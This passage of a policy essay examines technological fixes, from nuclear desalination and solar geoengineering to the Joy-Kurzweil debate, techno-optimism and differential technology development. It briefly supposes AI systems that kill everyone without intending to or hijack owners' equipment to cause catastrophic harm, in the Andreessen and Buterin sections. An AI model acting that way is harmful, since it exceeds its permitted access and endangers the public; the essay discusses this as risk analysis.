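He had "little doubt" that huge plants producing both electricity and fresh water would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. At first the water would be cheap enough for cities. Eventually it would cost less than ten cents per thousand gallons, which farmers could afford. He estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough capacity to feed more than ten million additional people every year.

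When the twenty years ended in 1986, those plants had not been built. Johnston mentions only small nuclear desalination facilities, which the Soviet Union had operated since 1964 and Japan and India built later. Weinberg and Lewis Strauss, working with Israeli and Egyptian engineers, had developed a plan for vast complexes that would also make fertiliser and chemicals, but President Johnson's administration did not pursue it. In 1968 Weinberg sent each major presidential candidate a paper on the idea. He argued that such projects were too expensive and too long-range for the free market, so the federal government had to pay.

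Nobody built the plants at the size Weinberg had in mind, so it is hard to know whether they would have met his price. His fix depended on a political decision that he could not get. The planner Richard Meier, who worked on technical solutions to social problems before Weinberg did, doubted that money would have been enough. He thought earlier complexes of linked industries had been "dismal failures" because their planners neglected settlement, laws, customs, marketing and management.

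### What Weinberg conceded

Weinberg anticipated much of this. He wrote that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. The peace based on the hydrogen bomb was metastable because an aggressor who struck first still had a large advantage, and because the gap between rich and poor nations would eventually cause trouble.

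He proposed further fixes for both weaknesses. Shelters and other civil defences would reduce the attacker's advantage, and desalination would reduce quarrels over water. For example, he thought Arab states would be less determined to destroy Israel's Jordan River project if Israel had a desalination plant in reserve. The fix for war therefore needed two more fixes, and one of them, the desalination plant, was never built.

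Weinberg also accepted that somebody has to take "a positive social action" to put a fix into effect. He wrote that "technology will never replace social engineering", but that it could give reformers more options and more time. This modest claim is probably true, but the extra time is useful only if people use it to deal with the causes.

In 1975 the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer agreed that safer cars and the polio vaccine made sense, because both fitted values people already held, but they thought Weinberg was far too optimistic about poverty. He replied that social reforms also have unforeseen side effects, and go wrong more often because they attack a problem at its root. He had a point, since a device that fails is usually easier to abandon than a constitution.

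Weinberg's experience with nuclear power brought him somewhat closer to his critics. He lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973 after publicly criticising reactor safety. He then proposed safer reactor designs, but also wanted to put the reactors in guarded clusters far from cities, under a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists. His way around social problems now required a permanent new institution. He never gave up on the hydrogen bomb as a technological fix, though, and late in life credited it with the peaceful end of the Cold War.

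### Safety features and substitutes

Weinberg's examples don't distinguish between the people a fix allows to carry on as before and the people who must change what they do. He admired the campaigner Ralph Nader for seeing that a safer car would reduce deaths faster than lessons in careful driving. A safer car is a fix for drivers, who can drive as badly as before and still be more likely to survive. But carmakers have to change what they build, and they may refuse if customers won't pay for the extra safety.

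When a law requires carmakers to fit a safety feature, the engineering still matters, because the government has to supervise a few manufacturers instead of millions of drivers. The law adds little if carmakers would all have fitted the feature anyway, but if none would have, saving anyone requires both the device and the law.

A substitute product does the same job as a harmful one without the harm. The chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting ones in refrigerators are substitutes. So is an electric car with a clean source of power, and Weinberg hoped that cheap nuclear electricity would make such cars common. Cigarette filters, another of his examples, are not substitutes, because the smoker still inhales smoke. A good substitute removes a cause of the problem, so nobody has to keep counteracting it. But people have to switch, and that may take a subsidy or a ban on the old product if the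 substitute costs more or works less well.

These categories overlap, because a law can require a substitute or other fix. Alignment, for example, is a candidate fix for loss of control of AI, since developers would build it in and users would not have to behave differently. A government could also require developers to do this.

### Three rules

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson tried to work out in advance which problems have a technological fix. They published three rules in the journal *Nature* in 2008, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists:

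1. "The technology must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution."
2. People must be able to judge what the fix achieves by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research and development has the best chance of making a decisive difference when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists".

Their main example compares vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both for a long time, with very different results. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works in a badly run health system as well as in a good one. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes their remark that American vaccination succeeds despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". People can also easily see whether vaccinated children fall ill less often. This helps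 doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators to cooperate, and it has limited the influence of opponents of vaccines. And because vaccines have existed for more than two centuries, each generation of researchers has been able to improve on the work of the last.

No method of teaching reading has these advantages. A method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next because results depend on the child, the teacher and the school. Experts disagree about which methods are best, and none has dominated for long. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century. When knowledge is not built into a device, people have to apply it through training, incentives and organisation, which is much harder.

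Weinberg's example of the hydrogen bomb fails the second of these rules, because nobody can measure how many wars the bomb has prevented. His example of nuclear desalination seems to pass all three. Desalination produces fresh water wherever the plant is built, anybody can check the price per thousand gallons, and both reactors and small desalination plants already existed. The rules help to predict whether research will improve a technology, but not whether anybody will pay to build it.

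In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz also point out that the rules are neither sufficient for technical progress, since research is always uncertain, nor necessary. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no established theory to guide him and no standard device to improve. The economists suggest asking experts to score each technology between 0 and 1 on every rule, then combining the scores so that a zero on any rule gives zero overall. Multiplying the scores would do this, and would also give a low overall score to a technology with one serious weakness. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, would give about 0.08.

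Someone scoring strictly by the rules would presumably have turned Volta down. Almudi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments use the rules to screen out unpromising routes, then support several of the remaining ones in parallel.

Sarewitz and Nelson's own advice on climate change is a reason for caution. According to Hill, they wanted research to prioritize machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over low- or zero-emission energy sources. Solar and wind power have since become cheaper fairly predictably as companies have built more of them.

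### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet with sunlight-blocking particles in the upper atmosphere, is much harder to judge. Particles from volcanic eruptions have already had this effect. bGlobal's *Блокиране на слънцето* (2026) reports that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by 0.5°C for several years.

The proposal fits Weinberg's description of a fix closely. Nobody would have to drive less or replace a boiler, and a few governments could make the decision. It also looks cheap. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Even with the highest cost and the lowest benefit, the return would be a hundredfold. But the cost covers only the cooling itself, not any damage from changed rainfall, any conflict over who controls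 the temperature, or the danger of having to continue for decades.

Solar radiation modification would have to continue because the greenhouse gases would still be there. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) concludes that these techniques could "only mask, not fix" the effects of warming. Carbon dioxide would also keep making the oceans more acidic, whatever the temperature.

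The particles also have a short lifetime, typically 12 to 18 months according to Roberts (2026) in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, which is much shorter than the five to ten years in Baum's account. The rapid warming after an interruption in the flights is called termination shock, and the US Climate Action Network warns that it would leave species and ecosystems far too little time to adapt.

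A mild version of this may already be happening by accident. Roberts cites an estimate that sulphur and other particles from human activity, mostly from burning fossil fuels, are offsetting around 0.5°C of warming. These particles stay in the lower atmosphere for only days or weeks, so some of that warming will appear as countries switch to clean energy.

The worry that a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions is often called moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who are protected from the consequences of a risk. Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, thinks people usually misuse the term, and compares geoengineering to seat belts, which may lead some drivers to go faster. Driving faster can be partly rational, because arriving sooner has value.

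Seat belts are still worth wearing unless the extra crashes from careless driving cancel out the protection. Geoengineering differs because its protection can end while the effects of the carelessness last. Suppose particles sprayed from aircraft offset 1°C of warming, and governments relying on them allow emissions that add 0.5°C. The planet is 0.5°C cooler while the flights continue, but if they stop, it becomes 0.5°C hotter than if the program had never existed.

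In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies* (2022), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. applied Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules to solar geoengineering and found that it failed all of them. On the first rule, he argues that the particles would not simply cancel the effects of carbon dioxide but would also change the climate in ways that nobody fully understands. On the second, he imagines a severe cold spell in Texas soon after the flights begin. Some people would blame the particles, others would call it ordinary bad weather, and scientists would probably be unable to settle the matter. Attempts to change the weather in the twentieth century repeatedly led to such disputes. On the third, there is no existing technology to improve, and a new one could be developed only on the Earth itself.

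Pielke's case is weakest on the first rule. If the problem is defined as the global temperature, the Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that particles lower it. Particles fail the rule only if the problem is defined as everything that greenhouse gases do. The result on the second rule is also mixed, because thermometers can measure global cooling but cannot show who caused a particular drought. The failure on the third rule is the most serious, because small experiments can show how particles behave but not what twenty years of them would do to the monsoon. But failing the rules is a reason to expect slow progress from research. To justify a ban, Pielke also needs the risks to the planet and the moral objections.

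### The argument over research

The proposed agreement that Pielke supports would go well beyond a ban on use. Governments would refuse to fund the technology's development, forbid outdoor experiments, grant no patents, and object to treating it as a policy option in international bodies. More than 60 researchers had signed the original call by early 2022.

AI Impacts credits informal opposition from climate scientists and activist groups with effectively preventing solar geoengineering research for years. The editor of a major climate journal eventually broke the taboo, and the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years. Outdoor experiments remained difficult. Researchers in Britain and Sweden cancelled planned tests after public opposition, and bGlobal counts only two releases of small amounts of particles since 2008, one in Russia and one in Britain.

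The lack of deployment is weaker evidence of restraint than the lack of research. Particles cool the planet quickly, so a government can wait to use them until warming becomes much more expensive. The benefits would also be spread across the world, and any one country or company may not have stood to gain enough to be tempted. Neither point explains why so few people were studying a remedy that might be worth trillions of dollars.

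Supporters of research point out that opponents say nobody has shown the technology to be safe, yet also resist the experiments needed to show it. Roberts interviewed Dakota Gruener, whose organisation Reflective has mapped the gaps in the science, including a twofold disagreement about the basic physics of the particles. These gaps are a good argument against deployment, but also an argument for more research, especially if a frightened government might one day deploy the technology regardless. The Royal Society puts the chance that warming will exceed 3°C by 2100 at more than one in three, though it takes no position on whether research should continue.

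Pielke accepts that a ban would prevent people from learning whether geoengineering works, but replies that the same is true of bans on cloning people for their organs. The comparison is only partly convincing. People object to such cloning even if it works, whereas many opponents of geoengineering object because they expect it to go wrong, and research could show whether it would. A better reply is that even an experiment that is harmless in itself can do damage, because research creates companies, careers and expectations that make deployment more likely.

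Research funding has been growing since 2025. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research* (2026), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts the worldwide total from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million, or about $18 million a year, half of it from public sources. Commercial and philanthropic sources provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone. That October, the company Stardust Solutions announced it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Its chief executive argues that the worst outcome would be for governments to discover in ten years that they need the technology and the research is unfinished.

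Britain has become an important public funder of research on cooling the Earth. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds speculative science, has a £56.8 million programme on the subject, according to a minister's statement recorded in Parallel Parliament (2025). The programme will support five small outdoor experiments, according to POST. The UK government says it does not favour deploying cooling methods and has no plans to do so.

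Some environmental groups have also changed their minds. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* notes that the Environmental Defense Fund now runs a well-funded research programme and that the Natural Resources Defense Council supports research. The essay's author, by contrast, supported research for years but turned against the technology as it became a practical possibility.

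Other governments are trying to prevent the deployment of solar geoengineering. *Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026) reports that legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills against geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states have adopted bans. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, wants a permanent ban and points to growing support for one among African ministers and small Pacific island states.

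A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme fully satisfied neither side. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* quotes its conclusion on solar radiation modification (SRM), another name for the technology: current science "does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change". But the UN paper also called for more research, which Church fears will make the technology seem normal.

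Geoengineering is cheap enough that some people fear one country or billionaire might start alone. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Competition between powerful states may be the greater worry. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, and that regulation has not kept up. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives officials four scenarios set in 2036 to rehearse decisions they might face. There is still no dedicated, binding international framework for geoengineering, even for research.

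## The argument that engineering will be enough

A fix for one hazard, such as a vaccine, does not guarantee that engineers can keep every dangerous technology safe. The best-known argument over whether they can began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for giving up some technologies before anyone built them.

### Joy and Kurzweil

Joy (2000), in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) because their products might be able to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a virus or tiny machine that copies itself can spread from a single mistake. Joy also expected that a small group or even one person could misuse these technologies, because doing so would take only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare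 materials and closely guarded information.

Joy proposed relinquishment: not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He admitted this would be hard to enforce. Companies were doing most of the work, so inspectors would have to check commercial sites and online activity, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

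The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought that giving up whole fields would make them worse. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it came from countless separate efforts to make things smaller. If responsible laboratories stopped, the work would continue underground, and terrorists might end up with the only experts. Sick people would also lose treatments that the same research could have produced.

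Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, which also copies itself. When the first ones appeared, people feared they would eventually destroy the networks they infected. Programmers developed defences instead, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and communication links. In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he argues that the defences succeeded because the necessary knowledge was widely available to responsible people, who could therefore respond quickly.

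Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this makes people more willing to release them and less determined to stop them, so a deadly threat would bring a much stronger response. He is probably right, but a stronger response may still come too late. The owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore the files from a backup, and programmers learn from each attack, but nobody can bring back a patient who has died. The low average damage from computer viruses is also weak evidence about a technology that might do most of its harm in one event.

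Kurzweil didn't claim that engineering would be enough, though people often cite him as the optimist in this exchange. He wanted regulators to oversee the work, police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and nanotechnologists to give up machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. By his own account, he and Joy differed over how broad relinquishment should be. In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he predicts that defences will grow along with the dangers, but he also calls for legal standards and calls the situation "a race", which implies that the defences could lose.

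Five years after Joy's essay, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) wrote *A recipe for destruction*, which condemned the US government for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The article called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Joy was therefore asking for engineering and Kurzweil for limits on knowledge.

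Other critics conceded less to Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the futurist Max More called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on future technologies. In 2001 the writers George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy in the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*. They doubted that the self-copying machines were feasible and saw relinquishment as a new excuse for government control.

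Their doubt about feasibility is a different argument from Kurzweil's. If the machines are impossible, nobody needs to defend against them, and the success of computer security is irrelevant. Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the machines were feasible, and often defended him against people he considered shortsighted. On nanotechnology, the doubters have been more accurate so far. Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but it hadn't happened by 2020. His guess that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 has held up better.

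### Andreessen's manifesto

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a much bolder case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that earlier technology caused. His examples include electric light for darkness, the Green Revolution in farming for starvation, and vaccines for pandemics. These achievements are impressive, but they don't show that every problem has a solution. Also, none of these problems threatened to kill the people working on it before they could solve it.

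Andreessen treats most talk of caution as an enemy. He lists "existential risk", "risk management" and "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a 60-year campaign to demoralise society. He claims the precautionary principle would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and he blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power plants. Because he expects AI to save lives, he calls the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder".

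Andreessen counts the people AI might save but not those it might kill. Even Bostrom's model includes a probability that launching AI kills everyone. Andreessen can leave that probability out only if he has shown that it is negligible or that engineers will eliminate the risk in time.

Marc Andreessen had argued earlier that the risk was negligible. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living creature that evolved to fight for survival. But the chess-playing AI in Baum's example kills everyone without deciding to, and an AI with no wish to survive could still help a terrorist.

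Andreessen's economic argument is more substantial. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of new technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. A government that blocks a useful invention therefore hurts the public far more than it hurts the inventor. But an invention's harms can also fall on other people, so the same reasoning supports regulating dangerous research as well as subsidising useful research.

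The manifesto drew plenty of criticism. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) cited the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of what happens when people neglect ethics and risk management in pursuit of growth. But fraud is a poor model for a technical disaster, and Andreessen's firm had not invested in FTX. Andreessen also denies being a utopian, and says he wants to take people as they are and test ideas empirically.

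He has since put money behind his views through Leading the Future, which launched with $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, reports that one of the group's targets, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI, gained support after the attacks.

In the recorded conversation *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological. He mainly means that regulation and other policy choices hold technology back. But if bad institutions can make good engineering fail, then its success depends on good institutions, and people have to decide what those should be.

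### How optimistic is a techno-optimist?

Kurzweil and Andreessen are both techno-optimists, but they are defending different claims. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, defines the general view as the belief that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He then describes three illustrative versions:

| Version | How far good prevails | How certain this is | Role of technology |
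|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but not decisive or sufficient |

People can mix these. Somebody might think that a wonderful future is possible but unlikely, and that only technology could bring it about.

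Danaher also sets out what any techno-optimist has to argue. They must state the probable facts about the present or future, choose the values by which to judge those facts, and show that good probably prevails by those values and that technology probably plays a key role in this. If these steps succeed, techno-optimism is correct.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* is Danaher's main example of an argument about the present. Pinker gathers evidence that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else have improved over the past 250 to 300 years. Using many measures is a good strategy, because a critic who cares little about wealth may still care about child mortality. But this evidence doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since life expectancy could rise steadily until the day of a nuclear war.

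Arguments about the future are harder to defend because nobody has the facts yet. Danaher cites Michael Keary's criticism of climate models that assume technology will improve smoothly. In the past, it has improved in bursts, and some breakthroughs depended on luck. Danaher concedes that nobody can predict technology reliably for more than a few years. He fairly points out that this is equally a problem for pessimists. But someone who wants a safety margin needs only a reasonable chance of disaster, while someone who says that no margin is necessary has to be fairly sure disaster won't happen.

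Danaher also considers an objection he calls the insufficiency critique, which holds that more technology is not enough to justify optimism. People have to create machines, and they can use many of them for good or ill. The nuclear bomb was a remarkable piece of engineering, but few people would say it began an age of hope. Whether optimism is justified also depends on which ideas people turn into technology.

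He thinks that a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and turn those into things that work. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a helicopter, for example, but his design could not fly. Selection is the difficult part. Markets select ideas that make money, democracies select ideas that most people like, scientists select ideas that survive testing, and regulators select ideas that comply with the rules. None of these methods picks out the ideas that will do the most good or the least harm.

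Danaher accepts most of this critique and concludes that machines and institutions are both necessary but neither is sufficient. He therefore rejects strong techno-optimism and defends only a modest version, which holds that technology could help good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on people choosing the right goals and building the right institutions, and they are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed.

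For this last point, Danaher draws on psychological studies in which people who believed they could influence events tended to do better, including patients with HIV or breast cancer. The studies are about individuals pursuing their own goals, so they are limited evidence about whole societies. Danaher also explicitly excludes the optimism of people who expect things to go well whatever they do. A patient who expects to recover regardless has a reason not to take their pills, unlike one who thinks treatment will work if they follow it.

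### What the claim has to assume

Even so, someone could reject strong techno-optimism and still think that engineering will be enough to prevent catastrophe. They might expect the future to be unfair and unpleasant but not expect anyone to destroy it. This narrower claim rests on four premises about each dangerous technology:

1. The danger shows itself in time for engineers to fix it.
2. Engineers can build an effective fix.
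3. Everyone who needs the fix adopts it without compulsion.
4. The fix does not create a comparable danger.

The claim requires all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give the whole argument a 41% chance. The argument's failure would not prove that a government would do better, because a regulator also needs to notice the danger and may need the same fix.

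### Noticing the danger in time

Computer viruses are good evidence that people can notice a danger early. The first ones caused limited damage, programmers saw how they worked, and defences improved as the attacks did. Many technologies also develop slowly enough for people to learn from small failures. When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

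Joy objected that the crucial step might be sudden. The makers of the atomic bomb knew their last step would be large and difficult, but a breakthrough in self-copying machines or organisms might surprise everybody, as the first cloning of a mammal had. Engineers would then have no small failures to learn from. Hillis's answer is not entirely reassuring, because people who get used to a danger may stop trying to fix it.

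People can also see a danger clearly and carry on. The physicists who built the atomic bomb began out of fear that Hitler would get one first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, argued for continuing. Joy thinks momentum was the more likely reason it went on, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists understood the danger better than anyone else, so more information would probably not have stopped them.

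### Building something that works

Engineers have repeatedly found solutions that earlier generations could not have imagined, which is the best reason to expect more such solutions. They can sometimes also remove a danger in the original design. Kurzweil describes a proposal by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle under which tiny machines could not carry the instructions for copying themselves and would have to get them from a secure central server. A machine that escaped could therefore not multiply on its own.

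Kurzweil admits that this is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic instructions. A fix for one self-copying technology may therefore be useless for another, and some dangers may have no workable defence.

Joy's example of a fix that engineers could not deliver is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that expensive local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was "nonsense". If an attacker launched 2,000 warheads and a shield stopped 97% of them, 60 would still arrive. A filter that stopped 97% of computer viruses would be useful, but a country with a missile shield that reliable could still lose its largest cities. A fix must be more reliable when a single failure would do more harm, so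 Kurzweil's comparison with computer security is less helpful in those cases.

Some fixes also depend on public money. Wagner, writing in Project Syndicate, points out that the scientists who first achieved fusion ignition, a step towards nearly unlimited clean energy, worked at a US government laboratory. Companies developing fusion power were also asking for government support. Relying on public money is compatible with these four premises, because funding engineers doesn't compel anyone to use what they build, but it contradicts the stronger claim that engineers can manage without government.

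### Getting everyone to adopt it

Solar power is the best evidence that people will adopt a fix voluntarily. Quiggin (2023), an economist who harshly criticizes Andreessen's manifesto, calls solar power the biggest single example in support of techno-optimism. The world went from adding almost no solar capacity to adding about 400 gigawatts a year, nearly as much as the total capacity of all its nuclear plants. Costs fell sharply, and markets now drive most of the growth.

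Quiggin adds that governments supported solar generously at the beginning. Solar panels also benefit the buyer directly, through cheap electricity, which many safety measures do not. But a cheap and proven product can still spread too slowly. Wagner notes that an induction cooking plate cost only $70 in 2023, but gas stoves had become part of America's culture wars. Wagner thinks that working clean technologies still need new policies to spread fast enough, and that techno-optimists should be the loudest supporters of those policies.

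An invented example shows how much the last few adopters can matter. Suppose that 20 developers are working on a dangerous technology, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. A fix cuts a developer's risk to 0.1%. If *k* developers adopt it, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Developers that adopt the fix | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
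|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 87% |
| 15 | 6.3% | 48% |
| All 20 | 2.0% | 18% |

Engineering succeeds in removing most of the danger when 15 developers voluntarily adopt the fix, but the five that refuse account for more than three quarters of the remaining risk. A law requiring those five to adopt it would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 6.3% to 2.0%.

The developers who refuse might also be the most reckless. If each of those five had a 3% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with 15 adopters would be 15.4%. A survey that found 75% adoption would then be badly misleading about safety.

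The example counts equally against relying on regulation alone. If no fix exists, a law ordering all 20 developers to install one leaves the yearly chance at 18.2%. The government could order them to stop work instead, but that would also give up the technology's benefits.

Full adoption of the fix cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by almost 90%, but that still leaves an 18% chance over ten years, which is far more than most people would accept. Reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take a better fix or fewer developers.

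### Dangers from the fix itself

Most successful fixes do much more good than harm. Kurzweil rightly points out that antibiotics and better sanitation freed people from terrible plagues, and hardly anyone would go back. Joy uses antibiotics as a warning because their overuse has produced resistant and more dangerous bacteria, but a side effect defeats the argument for engineering only if it is about as bad as the original danger.

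Joy thought this could happen with defences against self-copying machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an "immune system" for the natural world, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous ones. To work, it would have to operate almost everywhere and be powerful enough to defeat its targets. Joy feared that it might attack living things by mistake, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks their own body. Similarly, Clarke thought that a complete missile shield might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology behind it would also produce weapons far worse than missiles.

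Defensive research can create a danger before anyone has built a defence. Government and university scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people, partly to help the world prepare for future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought publishing the virus's genome was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium. They estimated that one bomb in a modern city could kill up to a million people, while a highly contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions.

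Kurzweil and Joy thought the researchers could have described useful findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and shared the complete genome only with colleagues who offered suitable security. But one careful laboratory can't keep a genome secret if another publishes it, so Kurzweil and Joy wanted scientific organisations to agree on limits internationally.

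## Developing protective technology first

Kurzweil and Joy wanted both limits on publishing the influenza genome and a large effort to build defences against viruses. Others who trust neither bans nor progress on its own have reached a similar position. They expect people to invent most dangerous technologies eventually, and want protection to exist first.

The idea is very old. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities how to withstand a siege.

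### Changing the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, particularly one that needs no rare materials or big factories. A ban that some people evade may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little smuggling does little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covers machines that copy themselves in the wild.

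He later proposed the "technology completion conjecture": if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. If so, a ban can only postpone a technology, but people can still change the order in which technologies are developed. Sandberg points out that nothing forced vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

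Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into advice for governments and others who fund research. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define four kinds of technology:

- **Risk-increasing technologies** do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. A method of making viruses more contagious is one.
- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code.
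- **Defensive technologies** reduce the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does.
- **Substitute technologies** replace the dangerous one, as solar power can replace coal.

A safety device works only if whoever makes or uses the dangerous technology cooperates, and they may not. Sandberg notes that the US military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defence can protect people even from someone who refuses to cooperate, so it matters most against terrorists.

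The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called the idea a "principle". By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues were calling it a "consideration" and had added that it was "not a substitute" for broader governance of innovation.

### What Buterin and Nielsen want

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the idea in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). He agrees that delaying technology does great harm, but thinks AI is different from other technologies and needs unusual care. He calls his approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential.

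In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for decentralised defences that work even if the wrong people are in charge, because the authorities can be the source of the danger. He gives Covid as an example. Government-funded research may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Some critics replied that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In his second essay, he describes what he would ask governments to do if the critics were right.

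He would start with liability for the people who use, supply or develop an AI system. He would also consider making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA-making machines against hackers. But the laboratory could still be judgment-proof, because it could never pay the damages from an epidemic.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armies. Any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign, which fits poorly with his distrust of central authority. He sees the pause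 as a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could five years earlier.

Buterin wants many defences to be open source, so that anyone can check and copy them, but admits that this can make it hard to earn money from them. One of his answers is "deep funding", in which jurors compare pairs of projects, AI models extend these judgments to thousands of others, and the results determine how to divide the money. This avoids a central planner, but somebody still has to provide the money.

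The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that markets supply some kinds of safety and neglect others. Customers stopped buying the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, after several crashes, and rival companies learned to build safer planes. Markets respond much less well to harms that are slow, hard to see or borne by people other than the customer, as with asbestos and leaded petrol.

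Nielsen thinks a wise optimist accepts that a danger may be grave and works to overcome it, instead of foolishly denying it like a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carry on as normal. Nielsen wants safety to advance along with technical capability, including kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply.

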